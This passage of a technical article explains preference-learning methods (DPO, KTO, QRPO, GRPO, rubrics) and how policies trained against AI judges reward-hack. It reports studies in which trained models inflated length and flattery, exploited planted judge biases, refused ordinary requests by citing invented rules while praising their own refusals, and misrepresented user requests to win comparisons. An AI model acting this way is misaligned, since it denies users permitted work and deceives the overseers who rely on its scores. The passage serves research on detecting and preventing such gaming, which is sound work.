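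A finite target is useful only if the judge's scores are accurate. If a judge scored medical answers within too narrow a range, the targets for those answers would be too small. *ξ-DPO* (2026) found that even a single margin for a whole dataset needs tuning to the data. When most pairs had small gaps, too strict a setting sharply reduced quality and caused repetitive text. Pairs with larger gaps needed a stronger margin.

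### Learning from single responses

Pairs are awkward when a developer has only one response per prompt, or when both responses are good and DPO would push one of them down. *KTO* (2024) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. *SLIME* (2026) gives its loss for a desirable response as

λ_D (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

where r is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and z₀ is a reference point. For an undesirable response the loss is λ_U σ(β(r − z₀)). The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for lopsided data, for example when users mark 900 responses as good and 100 as bad. In the original experiments, this method did as well as methods based on pairs, or better.

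The KTO loss is steepest when r is close to z₀ and flattens in both directions. DPO updates the policy most strongly on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, some of which are mislabelled, while KTO responds only weakly to such outliers. A developer who starts from scores still has to choose a threshold. If scores of 4 and 5 count as desirable, they get the same label, while a 3 gets the opposite label even though it is only one point below a 4.

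Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, learns from a numerical score for a single response. Without a second response, Z(x) no longer cancels, and estimating it by sampling is impractical. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, it would take about 10^40 samples. QRPO instead replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. These quantiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the original scores, so Z has a known value, β(e^(1/β) − 1).

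Every response now has a specific target probability. With β = 0.1, a response that beats 90% of the reference model's responses should become about 3.7 times as likely. A response that beats all of them should become 10 times as likely, and one that beats half should fall to about a fifteenth of its original probability. If both responses to a prompt are excellent, QRPO raises the probability of both.

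On LeetCode programming problems, each program's score was the share of tests it passed. QRPO raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%, and their margins of error nearly overlap. In chat, QRPO's policies also had less length bias than DPO's. QRPO needs extra preparation because the reference model must write several responses to each prompt for the judge to score. It also discards the spacing between scores, since a quantile records only rank.

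| Method | Label needed | What remains of the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A winner for each pair | The order |
| DPO with an offset | A pair and the gap between scores | A larger offset for a larger gap |
| RPO | Two scores | A target for the gap |
| KTO | Good or bad, for one response | The side of a threshold |
| QRPO | One score, plus scores for reference responses | The rank among reference responses |

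### GRPO and the size of a reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge has to work throughout training. GRPO, which also trains judges, turns the rewards for a group of responses to one prompt into advantages, which set how strongly training encourages or discourages each response:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows three groups of four responses scored from 1 to 10. The last column replaces each score with a pass (1) or a fail (0), with a pass mark of 5.

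| Scores | Advantages from the scores | Advantages from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 4, 6, 7, 9 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

The first group has a mean of 7.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.46. The best answer is slightly better than the others in the first group and much better in the second, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both the same advantage. Within a group, GRPO does preserve the relative sizes of the differences between scores. In the third group, the 9 is reinforced more strongly than the 7, whereas a pass mark would treat them alike.

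With the pass mark, all four responses in the first group pass, so the policy learns nothing from them. Graded scores avoid this, but only by treating a one-point difference as important. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 would also produce −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. Even if the extra tenth of a point comes only from chance in the judge's wording, the policy learns from it as strongly as it would from a large, real improvement.

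Another algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by the standard deviation. The best response then gets an advantage of 1 in the first group and 8 in the second. Sun and colleagues show that RLOO amounts to RPO with a squared penalty, applied to freshly generated responses. Because RLOO preserves the size of reward differences, prompts on which the judge uses more of its scale have more influence on training, even if they are no more important.

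### Expected scores and win rates

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used both scores and comparisons as rewards for GRPO. The pointwise judge scored each response from 0 to 9, and the reward was the expected score. The pairwise judge compared the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

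A win rate depends only on the order of the responses. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1. The scores give them advantages of 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. If the judge ranks them correctly, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The response that scored 8 gets about half the advantage it would get from its score, because its win rate places it a third of the way down from best to worst. However, comparing responses lets the judge separate two that it would have scored equally.

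Comparing responses in pairs also takes more compute than scoring them individually. A group of 8 responses needs 8 scores or 28 comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments. Even the pointwise judge, when it reasoned before scoring, needed as many processors as training the policy did. NVIDIA's shortcuts avoid most of the extra comparisons by comparing each response only with a neighbour or with one fixed opponent.

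### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lets a developer build a graded reward from checks that are each nearly binary. One medical question from Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending the safe dose. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the calculation steps and the patient's data. The rubric also includes an optional remark and a pitfall, failing to warn about overcorrection.

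In the version that adds up the checks, avoiding a pitfall has a weight of 0.9, which brings the total for this rubric to 5.3. A response that stops at 780 units gives a dose five times too large, but it could still earn credit for the formula, the calculation and the patient's data. Its reward would then be (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.45. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating can treat the dose error as decisive, which may be why the overall rating worked better.

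Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt, and compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The judge gave a single rating in every row:

| Basis for the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
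| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best row. A rubric written without a reference did no better than the reference alone, so much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. Turning the reference into a checklist added about 4 points. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics.

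Some parts of the rubric mattered more than others. In a separate test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Using the same general criteria for every prompt also did worse than writing a rubric for each one. Developers should therefore put more effort into covering what each question requires than into adjusting the criteria's weights.

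Rubrics help most when the judge is weak. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, rubrics from a stronger model raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with that model from 0.42 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha). After the same judge was trained on the stronger model's scores, rubrics raised agreement only from 0.88 to 0.90. Higher agreement alone did not make the judge safe to train against.

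Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. In that project, the combination did better than either reward alone. Another project added rubrics to mathematics training to penalise spurious reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss. For open-ended questions without reference answers, a method called QuRL draws criteria for each question from web pages and uses them as rewards in GRPO.

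## What goes wrong when a model is trained against an AI judge?

A policy trained against an AI judge learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including features that have nothing to do with quality. Training can turn a small bias in the judge into a large one in the policy. If training goes on long enough, the judge's score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

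Suppose a judge scores answers accurately, except that it adds half a point for every 100 words. If a 200-word answer and a 300-word answer are equally good, the longer one scores half a point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer wins 62% of such comparisons, so a developer who reads the labels would notice only a slight preference for length. A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns to add the same half point per 100 words.

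Suppose also that the policy's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and that length is unrelated to quality. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), so a lower β allows larger changes. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, this raises the average length by

50² × 0.005 / β = 12.5 / β words

The judge's preference does not change, but training applies it to every answer at once. The average answer grows by about 12 words with β = 1 and by 125 words, to 325, with β = 0.1. Fewer than 1% of the original answers were that long.

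The same reasoning applies to behaviours that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes such a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the original policy's responses. Suppose the original policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction in 60% of pairs. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally rewarded, agreement rises to 27% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.1.

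The size of the change also depends on the original policy. If it almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little to amplify. Under strong training, though, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can come to dominate, even if corrections receive higher rewards than agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues studied human labels, but the same mathematics applies to labels from an AI judge. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

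### Length, formatting and flattery

By 2024, researchers had found that preference labels correlate with length and that training easily amplifies a preference for lists and emojis. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges exaggerate slight biases in their training data, using 2,500 labelled pairs from a dataset used to train four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a structure such as a list, the labels favoured that response 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

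The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

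Structure was an exception, because people in this test liked it too. The judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. In Soumik's smaller test, people had at most a slight preference for markdown. So whether a preference for formatting is a bias depends partly on the questions and the readers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured judges, not the policies trained on the judges' labels. The clearest evidence that policies inherit a bias comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced one.

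### Planting a bias in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used two judges to reward a policy. One scored each response against a rubric. The other added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a particular layout, a tone of good wishes, and praise for the response itself. The researchers recorded the two rewards separately, so they could see which one the policy was improving.

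The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and on medical questions, with one planted bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the rubric score stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising. In the other two, the policy probably produced the favored feature too rarely to learn that it earned a bonus. The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success, but they found the same general pattern with a bonus of 0.3.

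The policy learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. It was exploiting the tone bias by step 68 of training on medical questions, but did not exploit self-praise on either task until step 460 or later. Features that already appeared in good responses tended to spread early, because training reinforced them along with the good work. Self-praise was at first more common in poor responses, so it spread later.

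The policies trained on instruction-following were tested on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias for a layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bias for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

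Training against each of the three biased judges made the policy worse at following instructions. The policy with the self-praise habit had the lowest IFBench score but the highest Arena-Hard score. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the decline. The researchers suspect that the habit happened to suit the benchmark's judge.

### Over-optimisation

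A policy can also improve for a while before it starts to exploit the judge. Return to the judge that adds half a point per 100 words, and suppose that real quality does depend on length and is highest at 300 words:

| Length | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 300 words | 7.00 | 8.50 |
| 400 words | 6.75 | 8.75 |
| 500 words | 6.00 | 8.50 |

As the policy's answers grow from 200 to 300 words, the judge's score and the quality of the answers both rise, so the training is working. From 300 to 400 words, the judge's score rises by another quarter of a point, but quality falls back to its starting level. A developer who sees only the judge's score cannot tell when quality stopped improving.

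Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs. When they then optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold judge's scores for those policies rose at first and later fell.

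They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the policy's responses. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score was

Best-of-N sampling: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

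Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking responses that score one point higher then still raises their expected quality by half a point. For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to be worse among the responses that score highest. This can happen when training leads the policy to write responses unlike any the judge learned from.

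Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they train no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula adds the amount of preference data as a variable and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

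### Reasoning judges and deceived gold judges

A judge that reasons before scoring is usually more accurate. In the March 2026 study that compared scores with win rates as rewards for GRPO, Liu and colleagues tested whether such a judge is also safer to train against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model. It scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges based on Qwen3.

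The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate both the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, giving larger rewards for scores closer to the gold judge's. They trained three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

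Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge over-optimised. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak in gold score and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them kept improving according to the gold judge. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster.

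The researchers found out why by reading some of the answers. In all 100 examples they inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge refused an ordinary request, claimed that an invented rule forbade it, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers designed to win high scores. The researchers added more specific warnings, but the gold judge still gave the refusals high scores.

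The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and behind only o3, which scored 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts, and the other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

In a smaller experiment, a Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, close to o3's scores on both. The policy had learned to misrepresent the user's request so that its own answer appeared to meet the requirements and the other answer to fail them.

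Agreement with the gold judge did not predict any of this. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, with what happened to the policies' gold scores:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
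| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only with GRPO | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet policies trained against the 14B judge did far worse by the gold judge's standard. Agreement is measured on ordinary responses, which are very different from those a policy writes after a thousand steps of training. A judge can therefore grade ordinary responses accurately and still give high scores to bad responses from a trained policy.

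When the 8B judge learned from much shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, the policies trained against it over-optimised more severely. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge also declined, though less severely than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have given the reasoning judges the same weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to fool one of them would also fool the gold judge. This would explain why the judges trained only with GRPO, without that reasoning, produced policies that fooled the training judge but not the gold judge. It would not fully explain the success against GPT-4.1, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to many language models.

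### Over-optimising a rubric

A rubric should leave less room for a judge's general tastes, but the judge may still misapply the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results using the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three checkers.

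| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress was false. The medical policy trained with that judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

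Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, and accepted material that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. A developer can reduce the first kind by splitting a compound criterion into separate ones.

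The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points while overall quality fell by 1.02.

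The likely reason is that rubrics cover what an answer should contain better than what it should avoid. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. During training, the policy's answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers ran each setting only once. A direct test would be to add more criteria about errors and check whether the decline disappears.

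This explanation is compatible with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that pitfalls in a rubric made no difference on HealthBench. HealthBench also grades mainly by what an answer contains, so a policy that pads its answers could do well on both the training rubric and the test.

### Limits, rubrics and changing criteria

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policy over-optimised with all of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. A developer who uses this penalty still has to find out how far the policy can move before it over-optimises.

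In the same experiments, policies trained against the 14B judge fooled it even when it used rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, a program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison is fair. The method requires no extra judging.

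They trained a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and checked it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, the results according to Claude were:

| Criteria ignored | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

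Ignoring criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. On medical questions the benefit was smaller, at most 2 points for this policy. The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop training at the peak if the developer can recognise it. The ordinary policy at its best was 10 points better than either of the others late in training.

Other methods change the rubric's criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require.

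### Independent judges and ensembles

A developer needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on to recognise the peak. An independent judge can provide one affordably, because it only has to grade a sample of responses now and then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so it would have been too expensive for scoring every response in training, but it was affordable every 20 steps. The checks by Yang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues both found declines that didn't show up in the training judge's score.

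An independent judge is an incomplete safeguard, since the Llama policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A judge from another developer helps only if it has different weaknesses. Asking the judge to compare answers without the rubric also helps, because this can reveal problems that the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how probable the same responses would be without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the frontier models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. It shows when the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric.

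Another option is to train against several judges at once, for example by averaging their scores or using the lowest. A policy then has to fool all of them to get a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. One would expect this if the judges share some errors, because if every judge adds half a point per 100 words, so does their average. As with Kohli's panel, a developer should choose judges that make different mistakes rather than simply add more. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles but did not test whether one would have stopped the deception.

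### New labels and human checks

New labels address a more basic cause of over-optimisation, which is that the policy's responses move away from those the judge learned from. In the example above, a reward model trained on answers of around 200 words has little data on 400-word answers. If people label some of the longer answers, the reward model can learn that they are worse. Relabelling with the same biased judge would not help, because that judge would still prefer the longer answers.

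Developers can also add labelled pairs that target a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected responses, had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon or vagueness, and kept the original preferred response as the winner. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4 to 5 points for flattery and structure, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. It is therefore best to measure a bias before trying to remove it.

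Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. This penalty changes the rest of the policy as little as possible, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect when a response agrees with a false belief.

A developer can also look for weaknesses before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) combined how often the starting policy produced each type of bad answer with how often the judge accepted it. They correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred.

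AI agents can help search training records for signs of exploitation. Wang and colleagues built one that compares responses from early and late in training, looks for features that have become more common, and narrows down when the change began. It found all six planted biases that policies had exploited, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each response separately missed three of the six, perhaps because a strange habit can look harmless in one response and become obvious only when it appears in hundreds.

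Human readers found the deception that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both missed. A small sample of answers can be enough for this check. If a policy uses a trick in 5% of its answers, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. If it uses the trick in 1% of them, the chance is 63%. The reader also has to recognise the trick, which is easy when a policy refuses to write a simple essay but much harder when it adds a plausible false claim to a medical answer. For specialist subjects, at least some of the readers should therefore be experts, and they should read answers from several points in training, especially after any sudden rise in the judge's score.
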